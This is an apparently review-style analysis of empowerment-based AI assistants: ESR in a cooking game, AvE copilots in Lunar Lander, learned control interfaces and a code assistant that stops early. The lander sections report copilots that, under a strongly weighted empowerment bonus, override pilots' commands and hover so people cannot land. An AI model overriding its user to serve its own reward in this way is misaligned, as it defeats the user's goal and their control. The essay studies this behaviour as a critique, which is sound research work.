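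In Asymmetric Advantages, the assistant can't stand in the user's way, so blocking doesn't explain why AvE still scored 23 points below random. AvE may have interfered through the shared pots, for example by taking finished soup and not serving it. Or it may have done almost nothing, while the random assistant occasionally dropped a useful onion into a pot. The user's score with no assistant would help distinguish these possibilities, but Myers and colleagues did not include that condition.

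Without a score for the user working alone, it is also hard to tell how much ESR helped. The random assistant is a poor substitute for that baseline, because in a room with six cells it is bound to slow the user down. The table is consistent with a user who could score 90 alone in Cramped Room, in which case ESR learned to stay out of the way but added nothing, and with one who could score only 40, in which case ESR more than doubled the team's output.

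### Following the user to the empty pot

Myers and colleagues illustrate only one behaviour, from Coordination Ring. One pot is nearly full and the other is empty. The ESR assistant waits for the user to put an onion in the empty pot, then adds its own onion to the same pot. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant follows the user's lead to increase the effect of the user's actions.

This fits ESR's reward, because if the assistant filled the fuller pot, a soup would start cooking whatever the user did next, and the user's next action would carry no information about whether it started. But a finished soup would also give the user the new option of plating and serving it, which ESR should value too. Myers and colleagues do not report how often the assistant chose the emptier pot, so the example shows only that it sometimes did.

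Following the user to the emptier pot can delay a soup. Suppose the first pot holds two onions, the user has just put one in the second, and the assistant is holding another. After that, the cooks bring one more onion every ten steps. If the assistant fills the first pot, one soup starts cooking immediately and the other after 20 steps. If it follows the user, both pots hold two onions and the soups start after 10 and 20 steps, so one soup is delayed by ten steps. The loss is greater if neither cook returns to the first pot, because its two onions and half the kitchen's cooking capacity then go unused.

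In the standard layout, a cook can reach both pots from the same corner cell and only has to turn to switch between them, so distance is not much of a reason to stay with one pot.

In a later study, an agent trained to earn points faced almost the same choice. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a cooking agent with many simulated partners and observed it in Coordination Ring when the top pot held two onions and the right pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer, emptier pot, apparently because it could rely on the partner to bring another. With an unskilled partner, it tended to turn and fill the top pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

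If that agent's habits are a good guide to what earns points, ESR's choice makes sense with a skilled partner but loses points with a weak one, and a user whose team serves less than one soup every two games is probably weak. The comparison rests on one example agent in one situation, but it suggests a general weakness in assistants that follow the user's lead. They work on whatever the user has started, even when finishing something else would help more.

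Real people may still accept a lower score from an assistant that follows their lead. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, had 80 people play with several cooking agents. People's favorite was an agent that collided with them least and that they rated as more adaptive and less frustrating than the highest-scoring agent. Jha and colleagues note that adapting to people can lower the score when those people play a poor strategy. Myers and colleagues' clone could not express a preference, so their results don't show whether a user would accept a lower score for an assistant that follows.

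### One clone for training and testing

The margins in the table probably reflect differences between training runs of the assistant. Myers and colleagues averaged over 15 runs in Cramped Room and 5 in Coordination Ring, and do not say how many they used in Asymmetric Advantages. If the margins are standard errors, as in their grid results, ESR's lead over the random assistant is about 5.4 times its margin in Cramped Room, 3.4 times in Coordination Ring and 2.4 times in Asymmetric Advantages. The random assistant's scores have no margins, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but the lead in Cramped Room is still unlikely to be due to chance.

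The ESR assistant seems to have been trained only with the simulated user it was tested with, so more runs would not show how it performs with other users. ESR's training procedure takes the user's policy as an input, and Myers and colleagues mention no second clone held back for testing. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, split the recorded games, trained one clone on about 70% of them and another on the rest, and used the second only for evaluation.

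Liang and colleagues did not test agents trained with a clone by pairing them with a clone, warning that such agents can exploit the test in ways that don't reflect how they would do with people. For example, a clone might always step left when someone blocks its path, and an assistant could learn to rely on that. This problem affects the comparison between ESR and AvE less than the comparison with the random assistant, because ESR and AvE both had the chance to learn the clone's quirks, while the random assistant learned nothing.

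The table also lacks an assistant trained on the game's actual score, which would show how much an assistant could have helped this particular user. Every team scored below 10 in Coordination Ring. The clone may have been too weak for any assistant to help much, or all the assistants may have missed an easy way to help.

### From clones to real players

Researchers have tested many other cooking agents with both simulated and real people. These agents pursue points rather than the user's empowerment, but the studies show how well tests with simulated people predict results with real ones.

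The most discouraging evidence comes from *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which paired each of four existing agents with a learned model of human play and with students in two other standard kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can pass onions over a central counter but don't have to. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup without the other.

| Agent | Counter Circuit, model | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, model | Forced Coordination, people |
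|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76.21 | 200 | 56.87 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44.1 |
| HSP | 160 | 41.11 | 180 | 60.55 |
| FCP | 100 | 22.55 | 120 | 35.34 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with the model but third with people, while COLE moved from a tie for last to first. The ranking changed less in Forced Coordination, but teams with people earned only about a quarter to a third as many points as teams with the model. Slow or inexperienced players would lower every score without necessarily changing the order, so the reordering is more worrying than the lower scores for anyone comparing assistants. But the final study had only 31 participants, so some of the reordering could be due to chance.

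In three other studies, results with clones and with people agreed more closely. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compared seven methods in all five standard kitchens, and the same method came first in every kitchen, both with clones and with 40 people. Zhang and colleagues' method also came first with clones and with 73 people, who each played in one of two kitchens. Liang and colleagues' method outperformed earlier methods with both clones and people, by a wider margin with people.

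In all three studies, the researchers' own method won. Researchers may be less likely to publish a method that wins with clones and then loses with people, so these studies probably make clones look more reliable than they are. Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, compared agents that others had built. Together, the studies suggest that testing with a clone can identify a method that is clearly better than the rest, but is a poor guide to how the others rank or how many points people would earn.

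People also change as they play. In Liang and colleagues' study, about half the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked, and scores rose over the rounds. A person can make up for a bad partner by doing more of the work, which narrows the differences between assistants, but a clone can't learn to do this during a game. More recordings might not be enough to close the gap between clones and people. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) studied clones of people playing the card game Hanabi, trained on at least 1,700 games. The clones reproduced common conventions, but not how people play in the rarer situations where they differ from machines.

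A team can also score well without cooperating. Biswas and colleagues counted how often one cook's action enabled a later action by the other that contributed to a served soup. With people in Forced Coordination, this count had a correlation of 0.81 with the score. In Counter Circuit, where cooperation was optional, the correlation was only 0.19. The agents there also ignored most of people's attempts to hand something over, from 70% for COLE to 98% for FCP. All three of ESR's kitchens likewise let a cook work alone, so its scores don't show how often the assistant and the user helped each other. A similar count would test ESR more directly, because an assistant that empowers the user should make more of the user's actions matter.

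Evidence on agents trained with clones, as ESR was, is mixed. In the more complex of Liang and colleagues' two kitchens, such an agent did better with real people than any other existing method. But *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained agents, including ones designed to take human behaviour into account, could stall even in Cramped Room. When a player left plates on several counters, for example, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

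The size of ESR's lead therefore matters. In Biswas and colleagues' study, HSP scored 1.6 times as much as COLE in Counter Circuit when paired with the model, but scored less than COLE when paired with people. ESR scored only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the random assistant, so that lead could plausibly disappear or reverse with real players. In Cramped Room, ESR scored nearly eighteen times as much as AvE, a lead that is much less likely to disappear.

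## Sharing the controls of a lunar lander

In the tests described so far, a program simulated the user. Du and colleagues also tested AvE with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, using two copilots. Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the right site, and one also received an empowerment bonus. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

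### The copilot and its reward

The flags that mark the landing site are in a different place in each game. Crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time loses points. At every step, the copilot receives the lander's position, velocity, tilt and spin, whether its legs are touching the ground, and the user's last 20 commands, but not the position of the flags. It then estimates the value of each of the six possible actions, which is the total reward it can expect after taking that action.

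The rule for sharing control comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The copilot discards every action whose value is too far below the best, then takes the remaining action most similar to the user's command. Similarity is the number of settings that match, out of two (main engine and steering). A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets how far below the best an action's value can be. If the best action is worth 100, the worst is worth 0 and the tolerance is 0.6, the copilot keeps actions worth at least 40. Suppose the user steers left with the main engine off, and this is worth only 30. The copilot overrides the command, but it may still steer left with the main engine on if that combination is worth at least 40.

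The empowerment bonus is a weight multiplied by the variance proxy, which measures how widely ten random flights from the current state scatter. The copilot's reward includes this bonus at each step, so the bonus also affects the values that determine which commands get through.

The random flights apply random commands to the lander with no copilot to override them. A copilot that ignored the user completely would therefore earn the same bonus for a given lander state as one that passed on every command.

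### Landing at an unseen site

A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper questioned whether this copilot works without the user's goal. It sees the user's recent commands and earns a reward for landing where the user wants to land, so it can learn to infer the site. The reviewer thought the copilot therefore combined goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance, a combination the paper had listed as future work. The researchers agreed that the copilot would implicitly try to infer the landing site, though without an explicit list of candidates. They said the landing reward was necessary because a copilot that focused only on empowerment could fail to help.

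The copilot has limited information about the goal. The game runs at 50 steps per second, so 20 commands cover only 0.4 seconds. A user who has been steering left for that long probably wants to land further left, but the commands don't indicate how far. Reddy and colleagues gave their copilot only the user's current command and found that this worked better than giving it a memory.

During training, the copilot also needs a signal after each game indicating whether it landed at the right site. The simulation provides this automatically, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that a real user could press a button. Giving this signal is much easier than specifying the goal in advance, but it means the lander experiments don't test assistance without any information about what the user wants. The comparison between the two copilots is still fair, since both had the same opportunity to infer the site.

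### Four simulated pilots

Before involving people, Du and colleagues trained copilots with four simulated pilots, following Reddy and colleagues' designs. Two are flawed versions of a program that had learned to land while seeing the flags:

- **Noop** never gives a command.
- **Laggy** repeats its previous action 85% of the time, so each action lasts 6.7 steps on average, or 0.13 seconds.
- **Noisy** takes a wrong action 30% of the time, such as going down instead of up.
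- **Sensor** steers left or right towards the flags but never uses the main engine, so it signals where to go and leaves the copilot to keep the lander in the air.

For each pilot, Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the bonus and one without. They then tested every copilot with every pilot, for 100 games with each of ten random seeds, and reported the best result for each pilot. The last column below gives the equivalent results from Reddy and colleagues, who also tested copilots with pilots other than those the copilots had trained with.

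| Pilot | Landings alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus | Best copilot in Reddy and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 18% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% | 38% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% | 23% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 46% |

The bonus helped the Noisy pilot most and made no clear difference to the Laggy one. All these rates are low, but even the program with full knowledge of the site and no deliberate flaws landed only 58.2% of the time.

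Part of the Noisy pilot's gain reflects a poor baseline. The copilot without the bonus reduced this pilot's landings from 11.6% to 8.5%. In one test by Reddy and colleagues, a copilot that also had no bonus raised their Noisy pilot's landings from 15% to 24%. The results for the Sensor pilot are even harder to interpret. Reddy and colleagues report landing rates of 6% in one test and 46% in another, and say they adjusted the reward in some tests to help this pilot. Changes in training can evidently matter more than the empowerment bonus did here.

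The Noop pilot gives no commands, so it can't benefit from a lander that is easier to control, and it gives the copilot no hint about the landing site. The rise from 5.9% to 9.7% must come from the copilot flying better by itself and sometimes landing between the flags by luck. Some of the gain for the other pilots may also come from better automatic flying rather than from the user having more control.

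### Twenty players

The people in the user study were aged 21 to 49, with a mean age of 25. Each practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without being told how the copilots differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first so that improvement with practice would not favour either one.

On average, players landed about 8 times in 50 games without the bonus and 16 or 17 times with it. The standard deviation between players was 9 percentage points without the bonus and 7 with it. If the bonus had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies (p < 0.0001). This is strong evidence that the bonus helped these people in this game, although they still failed to land in about two-thirds of the games they played with it.

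The experiment had no condition without a copilot, so the 17% doesn't measure what players could do on their own. Other studies of the game, described below, found that people rarely land unaided, so both copilots probably helped.

The simulations would not have predicted this result. Each copilot had trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot before people used it, and Laggy was the only pilot for which the bonus brought no improvement. People may make errors more like the Noisy pilot's, pressing the wrong key under pressure. It is also possible that the best copilot for Laggy in the simulations had trained with a different pilot, in which case the table is weak evidence about the copilots that people used.

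The copilots continued to train while people played. Another reviewer doubted that a copilot could learn anything from 50 games with a person after 500 with a simulated pilot, and suggested comparing the copilots before and after this extra training. Du and colleagues did not report this comparison. Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that adapting to the individual may not matter much for some users. Their Laggy pilot landed 29% of the time with a copilot trained with no active pilot, and 31% of the time with one trained with Laggy itself. But the Sensor pilot needed a copilot trained for it, so a person with an unusual style might too.

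### What the players thought

After playing, people rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With that many statements, at least one is fairly likely to show a difference by chance, so Du and colleagues also reported p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Statement (paraphrased) | With bonus | Without bonus | p | Corrected p |
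|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| My useful commands were often overridden | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| I got too little help | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| I got too much help | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot got better as I played | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| Parts of the task were easier with the copilot | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
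| I performed better with the copilot's help | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

Only the difference for making parts of the task easier remained significant after correction, though every other average also favoured the copilot with the bonus. With only 20 people, this is weak evidence that they felt more in control, but it isn't evidence that the bonus made no difference to how they felt.

The ratings for overriding matter most to the idea of empowerment. The copilot with the bonus made the lander easier to fly, but players still leaned towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful commands (4.5, where 4 is neutral). This is expected, because the bonus does not take overriding into account.

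Players also answered two questions comparing the copilots directly. The average answer was 4.9, moderately in favour of the copilot with the bonus, and the most common was 7, the strongest preference for it. The standard deviation was 2, which is too large for an average of 4.9 unless some answers were below 4. Some players therefore favoured the copilot without the bonus in at least one comparison, even though players as a group landed half as often with it.

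### Slower descent, and sometimes none

Players' comments suggest that the bonus helped by making the copilot slow the lander and keep it steady, which gave them time to steer towards the flags, but they had less control over the left and right thrusters. The copilot without the bonus was less consistent. In one recorded flight, it swung the lander left while the player was trying to go right. In another, it failed to slow the lander enough, and the lander crashed.

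Du and colleagues emphasise that nobody told the copilot to fly steadily. The behaviour emerged from the bonus, whereas earlier systems had used hand-written rules for it.

The game's physics may explain this. The random flights scatter more widely the longer they stay clear of the ground. The lander's current speed doesn't affect the scatter in open air, because it shifts all the end points equally. If the lander doesn't rotate, the variance caused by random thrusts grows roughly with the cube of the time in the air. A lander that hits the ground halfway through a simulated flight and stays there will have about an eighth of the sideways variance of a full flight, and almost no vertical variance. The copilot therefore gets a larger bonus by falling slowly and by not tipping over, since a lander on its side soon drops. It also makes sense that steering suffers, because the side thrusters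 turn the lander as well as moving it sideways. A copilot that uses them to keep the lander upright will sometimes work against a player who wants to move sideways.

By the same reasoning, the bonus should discourage landing, because a lander on the ground has almost no scatter. A reviewer asked whether the proxy would give the copilot a reason to prevent the landing, and Du and colleagues confirmed that it could. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the pilot and focus on hovering.

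To see how this can happen, suppose a successful landing earns 100 points, a failed one loses 100, and the discount factor is 0.99. A bonus of b points at every step is then worth up to 100b in total. Even if the copilot could land successfully right away, it would do better to hover whenever b was above 1. But the copilot can't see the flags. If it has a 60% chance of landing in the right place, an attempt is worth only 20 points on average, and hovering is better when b is above 0.2. With a 50% chance, hovering is better with any bonus at all. The penalty for running out of time would barely discourage hovering, since 100 points lost 1,000 steps from now count as 0.004 points today.

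The rule for sharing control makes the problem worse for the user. If hovering has a much higher value than descending, a command to descend falls outside the tolerance and the copilot replaces it, even if the user keeps repeating it.

A copilot might also avoid landing for reasons other than empowerment. Reddy and colleagues' copilot had no empowerment bonus, but its reward included penalties for speed and tilt. This copilot reduced the Noisy pilot's crashes from 70% of games to 16%, but increased successful landings only from 15% to 24%. The remaining 60% of games with the copilot ended in other ways, such as running out of time or landing in the wrong place. People who tried the copilot complained that it stabilised the lander too aggressively and slowed their descent.

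A simple penalty for speed and tilt might have worked as well as the empowerment bonus. Du and colleagues describe their baseline's reward only in terms of landing successfully. Comparing their copilot with one that had an explicit stability term would show whether measuring empowerment is worthwhile in this game. The bonus does have a practical advantage, because a designer can use it without knowing that speed and tilt make a lander hard to control.

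### Choosing the weight

Du and colleagues searched weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, chose 0.001, and kept it for the user study. They did not report how much worse the copilot was with weights close to the best one. A reviewer had asked for a fuller account because the weight seemed critical to whether the bonus helped or harmed the user.

To find the best weight, Du and colleagues counted landings at the right site, which requires knowing where the pilot wanted to land. The copilot didn't have this information, but the experimenters did because the game sets the goal. In a setting where nobody knows what the user wants, a designer would have no such score to guide the choice of weight. The bonus would have little effect if the weight were too low, and the assistant could stop people from finishing anything if it were too high. The designer could ask users whether they had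 succeeded, but those users would have to put up with badly tuned versions first.

The weight of 0.001 was chosen with simulated pilots and also worked for people, which is encouraging. But the game and the landing reward were the same in both cases, so there is no reason to expect that weight to work for a wheelchair or a robot arm.

Trying many weights also gave the copilot with the bonus more chances to do well in the simulations. Suppose Du and colleagues tried seven equally good weights, and chance shifted each measured landing rate by about 2 percentage points. The best of the seven would then look nearly 3 points better than it was. This could account for much of the Noop pilot's gain, but not for the Noisy pilot's 22 points. The user study avoids this problem because its participants had no part in choosing the weight.

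Other designers have looked for settings that are easier to understand. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, limited how often a copilot may override the user in Lunar Lander. One version gives the copilot a fixed budget of interventions per game. Another penalizes each intervention and automatically adjusts the penalty to aim for a target, such as overriding the user no more than 10% of the time. A user can understand such a target, but not a weight on the variance of simulated flights. However, the copilot still exceeds the target if the benefit is large enough. Tan and colleagues tested these copilots only with simulated pilots.

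### Other copilots in the same game

Lunar Lander is a common test for shared autonomy, but AvE is hard to rank against other copilots because researchers have changed the game so often that most of their numbers are not comparable. Reddy and colleagues found the standard game too hard for people, so they made the lander's legs more resistant to impact. Their 12 participants each played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, and all of them landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with its help. In *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2018), 16 people flew to a landing site that never moved, so the goal was never uncertain.

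Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, came closer to assistance without goals. Their copilot adds corrections to the user's commands and is trained to keep them as small as possible while meeting a general requirement not to crash. It never receives a reward for reaching the user's target. The same copilot helped people land between flags and reach a point in the air. Schaff and Walter penalised large corrections because they anticipated a version of the hovering problem, in which an assistant trained only to avoid collisions could succeed by cancelling the user's commands and keeping the vehicle still. AvE's reward has no such penalty, so only the tolerance rule protects the user's commands.

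More recent copilots use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. The copilot learns from recordings of expert flights, with the position of the flags removed. During play, it adds random noise to the user's command and then removes noise step by step, which moves the command towards something an expert might do in that state. Adding more noise makes the result more expert-like but less dependent on what the user wanted.

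Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, tested this with 17 people, who each played ten games alone and ten with the copilot after some practice. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, tested a copilot of the same design with eight people, along with an improved version called IDA. IDA lets the copilot replace a command only if the copilot's action is better for every possible landing site. It leaves a command to steer left alone, because the flags might be on the left, but lets the copilot replace a command that is about to flip the lander over, which is bad wherever the flags are.

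| Copilot | People | Landing sites | Landings alone | Landings with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, without bonus | 20 | Random | Not tested | 17% |
| Du and colleagues, with bonus | 20 | Random | Not tested | 33% |
| Yoneda and colleagues, diffusion | 17 | Random | 1.8% | 32.4% |
| McMahan and colleagues, diffusion | 8 | Nine | 14.0% | 68.2% |
| McMahan and colleagues, IDA | 8 | Nine | 14.0% | 91.7% |

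Much of the gap between IDA's 91.7% and AvE's 33% could come from the conditions, since diffusion copilots of the same design scored 32.4% in one study and 68.2% in the other. McMahan and colleagues' players flew with two joysticks, had only nine possible landing sites and played 90 games in each condition. They were also much better at flying alone. Du and colleagues' players could give only six different commands. The comparison within McMahan and colleagues' study is more reliable, and it strongly favours IDA over the plain diffusion copilot.

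McMahan and colleagues say that AvE typically performs worse than methods that infer the goal, because it does not directly help the user achieve one. They did not include AvE in their tests. Their criticism is reasonable for empowerment alone, but it applies less well to the lander copilot, which also has a reward for reaching the goal.

The diffusion copilots also sometimes kept people from landing. In Yoneda and colleagues' study, 6.5% of assisted games ended with the lander still floating when time ran out, compared with none when people played alone. With McMahan and colleagues' diffusion copilot, 13.8% of games ended this way. IDA reduced this to 0.1%, though the lander crashed more often than with the plain diffusion copilot (8.2% of games versus 3.6%). People also rated IDA higher than the diffusion copilot for how much control they felt they had and how much their commands affected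 the flight. Restricting when a copilot may intervene seems to address the complaint about overriding more directly than rewarding the copilot for keeping the lander controllable.

IDA needs more information than AvE. To judge whether an action is better for every site, it uses value estimates from an expert program trained with the flags visible. It also normally needs to know the possible sites. However, McMahan and colleagues showed that it still worked with a made-up set of goals in a robot-arm task.

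Results with simulated pilots again did not predict results with people well. Yoneda and colleagues' copilot raised the landing rate from 21% to 68% for a noisy pilot and from 21% to 75% for a laggy one, about twice the rates AvE reached with its versions of these pilots. With people, the two methods did about equally well. Yoneda and colleagues' copilot also landed between the flags 27% of the time in simulation with a pilot that did nothing, not far below its 32.4% with people. People crashed much more often than the passive pilot, so they may have helped with aiming but made the flying worse. In Du and colleagues' study, people landed more than three times as often as the Noop pilot had in simulation, which suggests that they contributed a good deal to the landings.

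Later results for this game are weaker evidence about real users. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduced the diffusion process to a single step, which takes 1 to 2 milliseconds instead of 10 to 19. The speed is useful in a game that allows 20 milliseconds per step. The paper's copilots raised a noisy pilot's landing rate from 26% to as much as 89%. But all the pilots were simulated, and the landing pad was always in the same place, so a copilot that imitated expert flights would head for it whatever the user did.

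None of these comparisons shows what happens when the copilot is switched off. Someone who learns to fly with a copilot that corrects their mistakes may not notice them. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Proximal State Nudging*, using simulated students in Lunar Lander. Their copilot estimates how much difference its help makes in each state and steers the student towards states where the difference is large, because these are neither too easy nor hopeless. After 300 games, its students landed unassisted more often than students who had trained with Reddy and colleagues' method or had practised alone. Srivastava and colleagues also found that giving a copilot more than 10% of the control did not improve assisted flying and made the students worse on their own.

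Du and colleagues did not test their players without the copilot after the assisted games, so it is unknown whether AvE's steadier flight helped the players learn or hid their errors. The copilot's bonus does not distinguish between the two, because it measures what random commands could do to the lander over the next few moments, which does not depend on the player's skill.

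## Later tests with people: control interfaces and code completion

The scores in two later projects depended on what the user did, unlike AvE's lander bonus. One project trained an interface to translate mouse movements or hand gestures into actions. The other trained a language model to complete the predictable parts of a programmer's code and then stop. People did better with the trained interface than with random ones, and most preferred the trained code assistant to an untrained one. Both results can be explained without assuming that users had more control.

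### The scrambled keyboard

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, studied interfaces that turn raw signals, such as eye movements or muscle activity, into the actions of a computer or robot. They wanted an interface to learn this translation from use alone, without labelled examples, feedback or any knowledge of the user's tasks. One possible score is how much the user's command x reveals about the next state s′, given the current state s:

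I(x; s′ | s)

This is effective empowerment over a single step, and its obvious flaw is that it ignores how hard an interface is to use. Scrambling a keyboard makes it much harder to use, but each key still produces its own character, so an observer can still tell from the screen which key the user pressed. A user who presses four keys equally often transmits 2 bits per press on either layout. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite this as a one-step case of their result that swapping an interface's commands leaves information unchanged.

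The fix relies on an assumption about people, which is that a confusing interface makes their commands more erratic. Reddy and colleagues therefore added the information that the current state carries about the command. This is high when users give different commands in different situations, but the same command whenever a situation recurs. The two parts add up to

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

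H(x) is the overall variety of commands. H(x | s, s′) is the uncertainty that remains about a command for someone who knows the states before and after it. The measure has to include variety because an interface that frustrated people into always giving the same command would also make them perfectly consistent.

The sum does not solve the keyboard problem in its purest form. Suppose the text so far makes clear which of four letters the user needs next, and each letter comes up equally often. On the familiar layout the user always presses the right key, while on the scrambled one they give up and press keys at random:

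| Layout | State to command | Command to next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Scrambled | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Random presses lower the added part by exactly as much as they raise the original one. The total falls only if confusion makes commands less varied or harder to work out from their effects. Commands can be harder to work out when a cursor gets stuck at the edge of the screen, because several different commands leave it in the same place. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a measure of goal attainment would not depend on how confused people behave.

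### Checking the score against earlier studies

Reddy and colleagues began with recordings from four earlier studies, which contained more than 540,000 time steps. Participants had used eye gaze to type with eight on-screen buttons or to make a simulated robot arm flip a switch or reach for a bottle, or had played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. Each of the five datasets covered 12 people, who had used both an adaptive interface and a plain one. The researchers estimated the information by training a neural network to distinguish real combinations of command and outcome from mismatched ones, much as in ESR.

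The score predicted how well people performed in four of the five sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation). This moderate correlation makes the score more useful for comparing interfaces across a group than for judging one person's. In all five sets, the interface with the highest average score also gave the best average performance, but with only two or three conditions in each set, guessing would often have been right too.

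The results also depend on which later state the score uses, a choice Reddy and colleagues made after seeing some of the results. In data from the 2018 lander study, whose rule for sharing control AvE later borrowed, the score at first had a strong negative correlation with performance. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so those commands revealed little about the next state. But a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the lander ends up. When Reddy and colleagues measured information about the state up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation became positive. They then used the final state for the bottle task as well.

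So the same copilot appears to reduce the player's control over one step and increase it over a whole game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the delay requires knowing the timescale on which the user wants control. They could check their choice against the players' true results, but the method is meant for settings where nobody has those results.

### Twelve people with a rotated mouse

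A score that ranks existing interfaces may still be a poor training objective, so Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who moved a cursor from the centre of the screen to a random target. The mouse's position set the cursor's velocity, but the interface rotated the direction by an angle that was random at first. Each angle stayed the same for ten short games, after which the program estimated the information score and an optimiser used all the scores so far to pick the next angle, for up to 30 angles. For comparison, each person also played ten games with each of five random angles, and the order of the two phases varied between people.

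In under 30 minutes, people using the trained interface were reaching the target much faster than with random angles, and almost as fast as a program that always moved straight there. The information score and performance had a rank correlation of 0.87, twice the average correlation in the earlier recordings.

The angles that training settled on clustered around 0 degrees, which is an ordinary mouse, and 180 degrees, where the cursor moves in exactly the wrong direction. The 180-degree interface is the swapped interface from the theory, tested here with people who could adapt to it. One participant imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and another found angles near 0 or 180 easier than those near 90 or 270. Training with this score therefore led to interfaces that people could learn, but often not to the ordinary mouse, which they already knew how to use.

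Random rotations are also a weak baseline, since unaltered mouse input would have beaten nearly all of them. People played up to 300 games in the training phase and only 50 with the random angles, so practice may account for part of the gain. They rated their sense of control at an average of 4.92 out of 7 with the trained interface and 4.08 with the random ones, which was not a significant difference. They agreed more that the trained interface improved over time (5.83 against 3.33), but the random angles could not improve.

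The final experiment had one user, Reddy himself, who played Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to convert the distances from his thumb tip to his four other fingertips into two thruster settings. After 200 games he could steer the lander, usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. Touching his index finger to his thumb fired the right thruster, and curling all his fingers slightly fired the main engine. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, so he descended by alternating between the right thruster and a combination of the left thruster and main engine.

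This mapping demonstrates the method better than the mouse does, because a designer would have struggled to work it out in advance. It is weak evidence about users in general, because the only player had helped invent the method and knew what kind of behaviour it rewarded. Eight numbers is also very few for an interface, a limit Reddy and colleagues attribute to the length of a user study and the amount of data their optimiser needs.

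Later work has changed the idea rather than simply scaling it up. *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes back to learning from reward signals that users occasionally give. *LIMIT* (2023) reverses the direction of the information. The interface has information the person can't see, and learns to signal it without being told the person's task.

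### A code assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues took empowerment to a tool that many people already use. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a code assistant that shows a suggested continuation, which the programmer can accept with a key press or ignore. Such assistants often guess too far ahead. The programmer accepts a large block and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Their method, called Empower, trains the assistant to stop sooner:

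1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how probable the real continuation is, token by token. (A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket.)
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total surprise is below a threshold η (eta).
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, so the rule keeps the largest number of tokens i for which

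−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

This is the same as requiring the whole stretch to have a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in range(` and the original program continues as follows, with made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the stretch | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 95% | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| `):` | 97% | 92% | 0.12 bits |
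| new line | 98% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| `if` | 30% | 27% | 1.88 bits |
| `grid` | 50% | 14% | 2.88 bits |
| `[` | 90% | 12% | 3.04 bits |
| `r` | 40% | 5% | 4.36 bits |

With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the line and leave the body of the loop to the programmer. With η = 4, it learns to also write `if grid[`, which commits the programmer to testing something about the grid.

The connection to empowerment is the upper bound already seen with ESR, the entropy of the user's action. Here the action is the programmer's next token and the outcome is the later text. Given the program so far,

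I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, and the programmer conveys little by typing it. The assistant may as well type it for them and stop where their next token would convey more. The rule estimates entropy crudely, from the surprise of the one token the program actually contains. If a token has a 90% chance and its only alternative has 10%, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, depending on which token the program contains.

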